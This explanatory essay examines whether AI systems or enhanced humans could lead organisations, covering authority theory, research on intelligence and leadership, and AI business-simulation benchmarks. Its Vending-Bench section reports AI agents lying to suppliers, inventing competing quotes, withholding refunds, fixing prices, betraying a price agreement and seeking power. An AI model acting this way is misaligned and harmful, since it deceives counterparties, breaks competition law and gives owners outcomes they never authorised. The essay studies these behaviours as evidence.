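# Could AI systems or enhanced humans come to lead human organisations?

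## What it would mean for an AI or an enhanced person to lead an organisation

Leadership by artificial intelligence would mean that an AI system, rather than a human, ran a company, a public body or some other hierarchy. A related possibility is leadership by people who have greater than ordinary mental capacity because of drugs, genetic selection or a brain implant. In both cases, the worry (for some, the hope) is that if machines or enhanced people come to think better than everyone else and deal better with emotions, ordinary people may end up taking instructions in organisations they used to run.

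People tend to confuse three questions: whether AI systems or enhanced humans could lead organisations, whether anybody could prevent it now, and whether it is inevitable. Each needs different evidence. A single well-run company with an AI in charge would show that AI leadership is possible, but would be almost no evidence that it must spread. A law that bars AI systems from leadership positions this year may fail against much stronger systems later, or may only stop them from holding the title while they still make the decisions.

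### Where the idea comes from

In April 2017 Jack Ma, the founder and then executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, predicted that in thirty years a robot would very likely be on the cover of Time magazine as the best chief executive of the year. Chief Executive's *Human CEOs Could be out of the Job by 2047* gives his reasons, which were that a robot has a better memory, calculates faster and "won't be angry with competitors". The magazine was unsure whether Ma was entirely serious, and he was not recommending the change. In the same speech, given in Zhengzhou, he said that machines should do only what humans cannot, so that they remain partners rather than replacements, according to The Independent's *Alibaba's Jack Ma forecasts decades of pain because of automation* (2017). Ding (2025), in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*, reported a similar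 warning from him eight years later, that AI should work to meet people's needs and should not replace them.

At the time of Ma's speech, machines could do little of the job. Chief Executive cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology, properly applied, could handle about 20 per cent of a chief executive's work, such as analysing reports, preparing staff assignments and reviewing progress. The estimate excluded communicating with people and inspiring them.

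In *The Now, New, and Next of Digital Leadership* (2023), the management scholars Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott described an emerging consensus that machines could, and maybe should, take over traditional management roles, while most people still saw "true" leadership as reserved for humans. They challenged that view, arguing that AI may serve employees' psychological needs better than human bosses do. In *AI as a Leader?*, a shorter piece for general readers, they expected digital tools to help leaders reach their staff, then AI to assist leaders with decisions, and finally AI to replace them. Human leaders would still have the work of "leading computers that, in turn, lead humans".

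The best-known statement of this idea comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman says "shame on me" if OpenAI does not become "the first big company run by an AI CEO". Cowen suggested that AI might run only parts of the company, such as the finance department, but Altman answered, "No, the whole thing." He expected AIs to be running most of a sizeable division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years". He also said that he uses the AI chief executive as a thought experiment when designing the company, asking what would have to be true for an AI to do his job much better than he does, and what stands in the way. Cowen (2025) highlighted the exchange when he announced the episode in *My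 excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*.

Cowen then objected that the public role of a chief executive matters more and more. Altman replied that an AI could probably learn that too, but he also imagined staying on for "the public-facing whatever" while the AI did the rest, "actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do". His expectation is weak evidence, since his company sells such systems, but his example usefully separates two parts of a leader's job. A person keeps the public role, and an AI decides what the organisation does.

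### Leadership, formal authority and real authority

Researchers usually define leadership by its effect on other people. *Beyond the Emptiness Machine* (Gerpott and Schyns, 2025) uses the standard definition: a process of social influence in which certain individuals motivate and enable others to work toward collective goals. This definition takes the goals as given, but when people ask who runs a company, they mostly want to know who sets its goals and decides how to reach them. Leadership in the full sense therefore covers setting an organisation's goals, deciding what it does, and getting people to act on those decisions.

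This describes what leaders do but not what they feel, and some critics think it leaves out the essential thing. Two professors who study organisations, Nick Butler of Stockholm University and Sverre Spoelstra of Lund University, argue in The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* that people want something "intrinsically human" from their leaders and that a chatbot is incapable of true leadership. They also concede that an AI chief executive might convincingly imitate care for its staff. If it can, their objection is about whether it should be called a leader, and does not show that it could not set goals, make decisions and get people to follow them.

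Economists distinguish two kinds of authority over decisions, and the distinction closely fits Altman's arrangement. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Formal authority can come from ownership, a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law. Whoever determines the outcome has real authority, with or without formal authority. In their example of a company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. They add that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

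A government minister may have half an hour between two meetings to approve a regulation on chemical storage that civil servants have spent months drafting. They have chosen which options to mention and which to drop. If she signs, she has exercised formal authority, since there is no regulation without her signature, but the officials have held the real authority over its contents. If she had known the subject well, spotted a clause she disliked and sent the draft back, she would have held both. Who holds real authority can therefore change from one decision to the next within a single afternoon. It depends a good deal on who knows more, which is also the cause Aghion and Tirole identify.

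If an AI system wrote the draft instead, the minister would still hold her office, have her half hour and sign the document, and people outside the building might not notice any difference.

It is hard to tell from outside who has real authority, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer has weighed the matter. A manager who approves 99 out of 100 proposals may be a rubber stamp, or may have a subordinate who knows what she wants. It is more revealing to see what happens when the two disagree, and whether she can notice that they do. The gap between formal and real authority existed before AI. By his own account, Altman does not now make all the decisions he imagines handing to a machine. In the same interview, he said that he "very rarely" gets to have anybody at OpenAI work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

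### Four positions an AI can occupy

In the mildest case, the AI is an adviser. It analyses, drafts and recommends, and a human decides. The Business Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is training an AI agent to automate part of his own job. The agent is an adviser as long as he weighs what it produces and can reject it for his own reasons. If he stops weighing its output, the agent is no longer just an adviser, even though no one decided to change its role.

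An AI can also manage tasks and staff. In algorithmic management, software assigns work, monitors it, rates the people who do it and perhaps disciplines them. According to Van Quaquebeke and Gerpott, people already leave some managerial chores to AI, including writing job advertisements, checking that tasks get done and giving feedback. The magazine Chief Executive reported that in 2017 the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio was having software developed to automate much of the daily management of his firm, Bridgewater Associates. A warehouse worker or a driver may well see such an AI as the boss, but it has only part of a leader's role because people higher up set its goals.

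An AI can also hold the real authority behind a human figurehead who keeps the formal authority. Altman sketched this arrangement for himself. Butler and Spoelstra call it a reversal of the Mechanical Turk, the chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen presented at the Austrian court in 1770. Spectators saw a mechanical figure in Ottoman dress beat nearly everyone, while a human player sat hidden in the cabinet underneath. In the reversed version, the public sees a human leader and the AI is hidden. An organisation can adopt this arrangement deliberately, as Altman proposes, or drift into it as its leader, like the minister, leaves more and more drafts unread.

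Finally, an AI can hold the office itself. A few companies say they have done this, including the Chinese video game company NetDragon Websoft and the Polish drinks company Dictador, which each named a humanoid AI bot as chief executive. Butler and Spoelstra think these appointments are probably publicity stunts, and the job title alone gives no reason to disagree, because a company can call anything it likes its chief executive. A press release doesn't show whether the bot has a recognised right to make decisions or whether it makes any.

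An AI does not have to move through the four positions in order. It can have enormous influence without a title, and even the highest title can come with no influence. It can also hold several of these positions at once within the same firm, for example by setting the shift rota without human oversight while only advising on a merger. The phrase "AI-led company" therefore means little unless it is clear which decisions it refers to.

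### Three candidates for the leader's place

Among AI systems, the serious candidates for the higher positions are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human input at each one, using tools such as a web browser, a company's databases or its payment system. Running an organisation consists largely of such chains of steps, and nobody can specify most of the steps beforehand. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next is therefore a poor candidate for any of these positions.

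The second candidate is the AI-assisted leader, an unaltered human who leads with continuous help from AI. The third is the enhanced person, whose mental capacity has been raised by drugs, genetic selection or a brain implant. Both are hybrids. The enhanced person has the extra ability themselves, so they can hold both formal and real authority. The AI-assisted leader gets it from an outside system, which raises the question, for every decision, of whether the leader or the AI made it. As the leader's dependence on AI grows, they can go from a well-advised chief executive to a figurehead with no clear point at which the change happens.

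The hybrids also complicate any comparison between "AI" and "people". Ma's robot was supposed to outperform executives who had only human memories. Today, an AI agent would have to displace a human executive who can use the same AI. Even if the agent outperforms unaided managers, we don't know whether it would outperform her.

### From greater ability to leadership

Most predictions that AI will lead organisations assume that AI will become better than people at leading, and that organisations choose the most capable leader they can get. The same argument can be made for enhanced people.

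*Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports a February 2026 talk in New Delhi in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would at some point make a better chief executive of a major company "than any executive, certainly me". He added that early versions might be only a couple of years away. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) relays a Forbes interview in which he said that he ultimately wants to hand OpenAI over to an AI, since an organisation that aims to build AI able to run companies should not exempt itself. He was more guarded about the coming model GPT-6. When Cowen asked whether it could teach him what he needs to know about doing business in a foreign country, Altman said he did not expect it to have "those intangibles" and would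 go on consulting human experts.

Even if the first premise is true without reservation, several steps are missing before the conclusion follows.

One of them is appointment. Someone with the right to fill the post must give it to the AI, and must choose on ability rather than loyalty, family, familiarity or looks. An incumbent's goodwill is not enough, because in most companies the board appoints the chief executive.

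The people who carry out a leader's decisions must also accept them. Under Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does, and only within a range that the worker will accept. Altman told Cowen that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if that's irrational". He thought that employees and society at large might take much longer to get comfortable with an AI in charge than the AI would take to become good at making decisions.

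The law has to allow it as well. Whoever holds an office has powers to sign and to bind others, and duties for which somebody must answer, and the legal system determines what kind of being can have them. Legitimacy is a separate question, which is whether greater ability gives anyone, human or not, a right to direct other people. An organisation might be able to put a more capable machine in charge lawfully, with staff who comply, and still have no good answer for an employee who asks why she should obey it.

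For AI leadership to be possible, these steps need to hold together only once, in one organisation. For it to be inevitable, they must hold nearly everywhere and keep holding, however people resist. Someone who wants to prevent it has to block only one step, but must keep it blocked. The figurehead arrangement avoids many of these steps. An AI that decides behind a human chief executive needs neither appointment to the post nor the legal capacity to hold it, and the staff may never have to consider whether they would accept a machine as their superior.

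## Whether the most capable people become leaders

Nobody can yet use AI systems to test whether organisations choose the most capable leader available, but there are decades of data on people. If organisations often pass over their brightest members, an AI would need more than superior intelligence to become a leader. Superior intelligence might even be a disadvantage if very bright leaders do worse than fairly bright ones.

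### How closely intelligence and leadership go together

Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined the results of 151 independent samples from 96 sources in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004). They estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The estimate rises to 0.27 after a correction for range restriction. People in such studies have often already been through some selection, so they differ less in intelligence than the general public does, which lowers the measured correlation.

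A correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership is weak. In a randomly chosen pair of people, the more intelligent one also ranks higher in leadership about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This estimate assumes that the two traits are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter. The pair's differences in intelligence and leadership then have the same correlation, r, as the traits themselves, and the chance that both differences point the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Under the same assumptions, even someone who is 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) ahead of another person has only about a 65 per cent chance of ranking higher in leadership.

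"Leadership" in these studies can mean that others see someone as a leader, or that the person gets results. A meta-analysis by Judge, Colbert and Ilies found that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceptual measures of leadership, and that perceived intelligence was more closely related to leadership than scores on written tests were. Looking clever may help someone to be seen as a leader, or people may assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports that the same meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.17 between tested intelligence and subjective outcomes such as perceived effectiveness.

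Other traits may explain part of even this modest relation between intelligence and leadership. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) pointed out that earlier meta-analyses examined one trait at a time and found similar figures, 0.21 for intelligence and between 0.16 and 0.24 for aspects of personality. Without analysing the traits together, nobody can tell whether their effects are separate.

### Leaders who are too far above the group

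The 59 per cent figure is based on the assumption that each increase in intelligence helps by the same amount. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued against this assumption and built four models of how intelligence affects a person's influence over a group, each adding an assumption to the previous model.

In Simonton's simplest model, people accept a leader who solves problems better than they do. Someone with an IQ of 100 outscores half the population. With the standard deviation of 16 points that Simonton used, someone at 116 outscores 84 per cent and someone at 132 outscores 98 per cent. A higher IQ therefore always brings more followers in this model, but each of these steps adds fewer than the last.

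His second model adds comprehension. People can follow a leader only if the gap is no more than about one standard deviation. A leader at 108 has the most people within reach, the 38 per cent of the population who score between 92 and 108. The third model adds rivals, since anyone brighter than the leader can challenge the leader's judgement. Let z be the leader's distance above the group average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) the share of the group that scores below that point. The leader's influence is then the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

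[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which corresponds to an IQ of 119 in the general population. The fourth model shifts the whole curve to fit the group, so if the average member has an IQ of 110, the best leader has an IQ of about 129.

Antonakis and his co-authors, including Simonton, published the first direct test more than thirty years later. They studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, and had scores from a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 of them. On average, nearly eight subordinates, peers and superiors anonymously rated each manager on behaviour that people associate with good leaders. The researchers divided this behaviour into "transformational" (inspiring people, making them think, attending to them individually) and "instrumental" (setting strategy, watching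 the business environment, removing obstacles to the work). They assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, in which case the theory predicted that ratings would peak at a leader's IQ of 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, a difference within sampling error.

The downward half of the curve is based on few people. The managers' average score was about 111, and their scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about ten of the 171 scored 130 or more. The predicted mirror image, in which the least and most intelligent managers would be rated the most passive or fault-finding, did not appear. The authors called for larger and more varied samples before anyone draws definite conclusions.

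Antonakis and colleagues also warn that a leader whom co-workers rate poorly may still be objectively effective. They expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more about tasks and less about relationships. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that very intelligent leaders will have less trouble in strategic roles, where others judge them mainly on whether they meet their targets.

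American presidents offer a rough comparison between popularity and performance. The brightest entered office with the narrowest margins of victory but did better once there. Their narrow margins fit a 1969 remark by the psychologist Gibb, quoted by Antonakis and colleagues, that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.56 between experts' ratings of presidents and a trait called Intellectual Brilliance, which raters scored from biographical extracts with the names removed. The trait is much broader than intelligence and includes wide interests, curiosity, inventiveness and some wisdom and idealism. Estimated IQ alone correlated with performance at only 0.31 to 0.34, and added nothing statistically significant once Simonton accounted for factors such as years in office,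 wars and scandals.

No president in the sample took an IQ test for the study, and the original IQ estimates covered only eight of them, so Simonton filled in the rest statistically. Even with names removed, the extracts still reflect the opinions of biographers who knew which presidents history admires. The figures give some support to the idea that intellect helps more with doing the job than with getting it, but they don't show how much more.

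### The traits of Swedish chief executives at eighteen

Sweden has much better data on who gets the job. Military service was compulsory there for decades, and the army tested nearly every man at about 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the results for 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010. Some 26,000 of the men had run a company by then. They had taken the tests long before their careers, so experience of running a company cannot explain their scores.

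The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each conscript and gave him a mark for "non-cognitive ability". Psychologists gave high marks to young men who were outgoing, persistent, independent and emotionally stable, showed initiative, and were willing to take responsibility.

The median chief executive of a large company (assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or about 1.3 billion dollars) had scored above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and above 92 per cent in non-cognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability. The median one was also taller than 74 per cent of men.

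Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive. The interview mark got 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. They calculated that an extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 95 per cent of the population on the weighted combination of the three measures.

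Many men still had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company chief executive. Some became doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run anything. But among those who went into corporate management, the men who outscored that median and did not run a large company in those seven years outnumbered the large-company chief executives by more than 100 to 1. There are few such posts, so most able people would miss out under any method of selection. However, if these traits alone had decided who was chosen, the chief executives would have come from the very top of the distribution, and they did not.

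Ownership explains some of the difference. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of companies without a controlling family. Adams and colleagues suggest that these families compromise by choosing from a small pool of relatives, or that the relatives make up for lower ability with connections and an early start in business. They conclude that good traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient, and that the skills that make a chief executive are hard to measure. Their data cover only men, and are better evidence of who gets appointed than of who does the job well.

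### Emotional intelligence and who measures it

In the interview, the army's psychologists noted whether a young man was calm and outgoing. They did not measure emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, and a calm, outgoing man could still read other people badly. The heavy weight on the interview therefore does not confirm the popular belief that emotional intelligence matters more for leaders than IQ.

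The measured link between emotional intelligence itself and leadership depends heavily on who supplies the ratings. Harms and Credé's 2010 meta-analysis of 62 samples, *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational and Transactional Leadership*, found a correlation of 0.59 when the same person rated both the leader's emotional intelligence and the leader's transformational behaviour. The correlation fell to 0.12 when different people rated them. In the earlier comparison of two people, the more emotionally intelligent one would rank higher on transformational behaviour about 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 54 per cent in the second.

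Most of the apparent effect therefore seems to come from the rater. Managers who think well of themselves rate themselves highly on both forms, and employees who like their manager rate the manager highly on both. Many researchers distrust self-rated questionnaires for this reason and because the questions overlap with ordinary personality tests. They prefer ability tests, which set problems about emotions and score the answers. Defenders of the questionnaires reply that ability tests measure what people can do at their best, while staff are affected by what a leader usually does. Ability tests also tended to show weaker links with leadership than questionnaires did, so a high score on one is little evidence that a person or an AI can lead.

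### What carries over to AI

The human data undermine the idea that the most able people automatically become leaders. An AI would not have to surpass the most brilliant person in the country to be a better choice than the current chief executive, because the most brilliant person seldom has the job.

The low correlations describe differences within the narrow human range, so a much larger gap in intelligence could still have a large effect. If the straight-line relation at 0.27 continued without limit, a candidate ten standard deviations more intelligent than a rival would rank higher in leadership about 98 per cent of the time. There is no evidence that the relation continues that far, and it is unclear what an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the human average, would mean for a machine. In people, mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, so one score can help predict many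 skills, including some the test doesn't measure. An AI, however, can be far better than every human at one skill and worse than a competent manager at another.

Taken literally, Simonton's curve predicts the opposite. An AI ten standard deviations above its staff in intelligence would have almost no influence, because nobody could understand it. But the model assumes that leaders do not simplify their message, since bright people who do so risk sounding condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. An AI can write separate explanations for the board and the night shift, without either group seeing the other's. Antonakis and colleagues note that if everyone accepted a simplified message, comprehension would stop mattering and the simplest model would apply again.

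Even under that model, superhuman intelligence would win a leader little extra support. A person with an IQ of 132 already outscores 98 per cent of the population, so further intelligence can win over only the remaining 2 per cent, though it may still produce much better decisions. Simonton also worried that a very cerebral leader seems unlike the rest of the group. Simplifying does not solve that problem, and an AI is more unlike its staff than any human leader is.

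People become leaders partly because they want the job and know the right people, and sometimes because they own the company or are related to someone who does. These advantages have no obvious equivalent in an AI, which depends on a person who has them to put it forward. A founder with a controlling stake could appoint an AI that no recruitment panel would choose, or reject a far better one because he has promised the company to his daughter.

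## How well AI runs a business so far

Most of the evidence on how well AI runs a business comes from simulations, where no real money is at stake. A smaller part comes from real shops, where an AI made many of the decisions and people did the physical work.

### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), one of the broadest simulations, comes from Princeton University and puts AI agents in charge of NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software by subscription. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 simulated days. Its score is the cash in the bank on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

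The agent has 34 tools, which it uses to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, add server capacity, negotiate with corporate clients and post on a simulated social network. It can also search a 19-table database that includes orders, cancellations and support tickets, and write its own programs to analyse the data.

NovaMind's potential customers belong to 26 groups with different tastes and budgets. Each simulated customer demands a minimum quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if a plan they can afford clears that minimum, and cancel if no plan does any longer. The agent never sees these thresholds and has to infer them from sales, complaints and cancellations. In simplified form, the number of potential customers who turn up on a given day depends on:

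reputation × unsold part of the market × state of the economy × publicity × (response to advertising + word of mouth)

Because these factors multiply, a company with half the reputation attracts half as many people with the same advertising. A mistake in customer support can therefore make marketing spending less effective weeks later. The company pays its costs immediately but receives revenue on billing days, and research takes time to produce results. Competitors also catch up, and in the standard version this raises customers' expectations by between a fifth and a half of the company's general improvements. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at one group.

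Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some results from their July 2026 revision. The Claude models come from the AI company Anthropic, and the GPT models from OpenAI.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
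| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |
| A fixed rule without AI | $15.8 million | not applicable |

Across all the models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.7 was cautious, mostly cutting spending and waiting, but it did not make a profit even in its best run, which ended with about $71,000.

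The best agents did the kind of work a finance department does. Opus 4.8 sorted customers by how long they had stayed, used past renewals to estimate how many would cancel, and projected the next week's income. Fable 5 spent 88 per cent of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20. The computing for Fable 5's best run cost $265.

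The models were not reliable, though. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All the runs used the same random seed, which fixes much of the luck in the simulated market, so most of the difference probably came from the model's own choices. Three runs per model are too few to tell how often each would fail. One bankruptcy in three runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent.

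The profit figures also don't show what happened to the companies. In its best run, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway. Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Of the three, only Fable 5 still had a working business in the final week. The score counts only cash, so an agent isn't penalised for running the company down before the end, but an owner with $11.3 million in cash would much rather still have subscribers too.

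### The rule that beat every model

The fixed rule is very simple. Under it, the business offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and targets a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It matches server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

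The rule had two advantages over the models in this comparison. First, Chen and colleagues chose it by grid search, trying all 24 combinations of a few settings and keeping the one that earned the most. They ran these trials on the same 500 simulated days, with the same random seed, that they then used to compare the rule with the models. Second, the rule used the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group, while the models had to work this out from sales data.

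The rule shows that steady investment in one well-chosen group was enough to make a large profit without clever adaptation, but it is not evidence that a person or an AI could have identified the right group and the right amount to spend on the first day.

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported the June results, with best runs of $47.2 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the rule, which scored $15.8 million, the same as in July. One of Fable 5's June runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in Fable 5's other two runs Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests. The July figures may come from new runs or from changes to the test, but either way, GPT-5.5's fall from $21.3 million to $33,000 is a good reason not to take the exact amounts seriously.

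The software around a model also affects its results. Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 and Sol acted less often and earned less inside the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex than in the researchers' own plain set-up. They suspect the reason was the assistants' built-in instructions, which were written for programming.

In a shorter, 50-day version, no model finished with more cash than it started with. This is limited evidence of incompetence, because even Fable 5's best long run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, before its investments paid off. Still, an agent that knew it had only 50 days could have invested less.

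Chen and colleagues write that an agent faces the same challenges as a human chief executive, but they report no human players, so it is unknown whether an experienced software executive would have beaten Fable 5 or gone bankrupt. They estimate that about $2.2 billion was attainable, but present this as a rough ceiling, not the result of a strategy anyone could follow. To calculate it, they added up the revenue from all 26 groups at the highest prices each would bear, subtracted the costs, and cut the result by about half to allow for delays and lost customers. The July revision has no results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

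### An earlier test against people

In an older experiment, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had both people and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, play the same business game (Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and colleagues, 2024, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*). In the first half of 2024, 344 people, including students and senior executives of a South Asian bank, ran a simulated car company in a market modelled on the American one. Each round represented a year. Players tried to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board.

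GPT-4o beat the best students on most measures, including market share and profit, but the virtual board fired it sooner. The AI had tuned the company closely to the conditions it knew, and coped badly with shocks such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The bank's executives made much the same mistake and also lost their jobs early, while the best students had kept more room to adapt.

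GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, so the result is mostly of historical interest. It is still a useful example of a leader that is ahead on every quarterly figure until the board dismisses it. An average over ordinary years would have ranked the AI first, but it would have left out the risk of a single bad year, which can bankrupt a company.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI agents run organisations, uses a much smaller business. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses ten days' payments is bankrupt. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries come late or not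 at all, and customers demand refunds. The main score is the average final balance over five runs.

The best scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, according to TechFeed. That is more than 22 times the starting money. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* compares the models with a "human baseline" of $63,000, but this is apparently an estimate of what good play could earn, not an actual score.

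A model that runs one simulated business well may do worse at another. Fable 5 had the best result at NovaMind, but Chen and colleagues cite an average of about $5,700 for it on Vending-Bench 2, less than the older Opus 4.6 earned. They explain that a vending agent can make steady gains once it has found decent suppliers and products, whereas NovaMind has to lose money for weeks before its investments bring any return. Because the two simulations rank these models differently, neither is strong evidence of how well a model would run a real company that resembles neither of them.

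### How the agents made their money

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in July 2026. Each used a human pseudonym, which hid from its rivals which model it was but not that it was an AI. TechFeed reports that Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

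Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one of Sol's methods. All three competing agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. After the other two agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller.

Opus 5 also acted unfairly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that it invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and failed to pay refunds. It also coordinated prices with competitors, although it had noted that the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, was relevant. TechRepublic links this conduct to the $11,182 record, which it says was set in the competitive version of the test. TechFeed, whose account is more detailed, says the record was set in the version in which an agent runs its machine alone. Days before these reports,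 Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had all deceived others and sought power over them to win. It found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, though the model still joined price cartels, less often than its predecessors.

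The other results conflict with the idea that honesty costs an AI money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the old habits. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a customer who depended on it for stock, so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Yet its vending profits were poor. In April, Sam Altman claimed that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, and that Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). He was praising his own company's product, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

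Another possible explanation for Opus 4.8's low earnings is that others could take advantage of it. According to a comment relayed by Backlist on the model's system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with each model, one of Opus 4.8's failings was weak robustness against adversarial agents. A good human buyer does not lie to suppliers but does not believe everything they say either. Opus 4.8 seems to have been honest but too trusting, and an equally honest but more sceptical model might have earned more without cheating anyone.

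The simulation may make lying too profitable. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because another AI model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would accept. The score also leaves out fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation. TechRepublic also warns that the result does not prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

Even so, the price-fixing matters to anyone who might put an AI in charge. Human executives fix prices too, sometimes for years, so the practice does not disqualify AI from leading any more than it disqualifies people. But an owner who tells an agent to make as much money as possible may get both the profit and an illegal agreement the owner never asked for. An owner who wants a profitable business within the law has to find out whether the agent will obey the law when nobody is watching, and the final bank balance does not show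 this.

### Real shops

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic moved from simulation to a real shop. In Project Vend, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the agent's wholesaler, without its knowledge.

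Anthropic (2025) reported in *Project Vend* that a shop run by an AI agent lost money, with its value falling from about $1,000 to under $800. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. After an employee's request for a metal cube set off a craze, it sold the cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into repeated discounts, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account that it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business, but thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

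A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer Claude models ran the shop with software that tracked customers, stock and costs, and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer.

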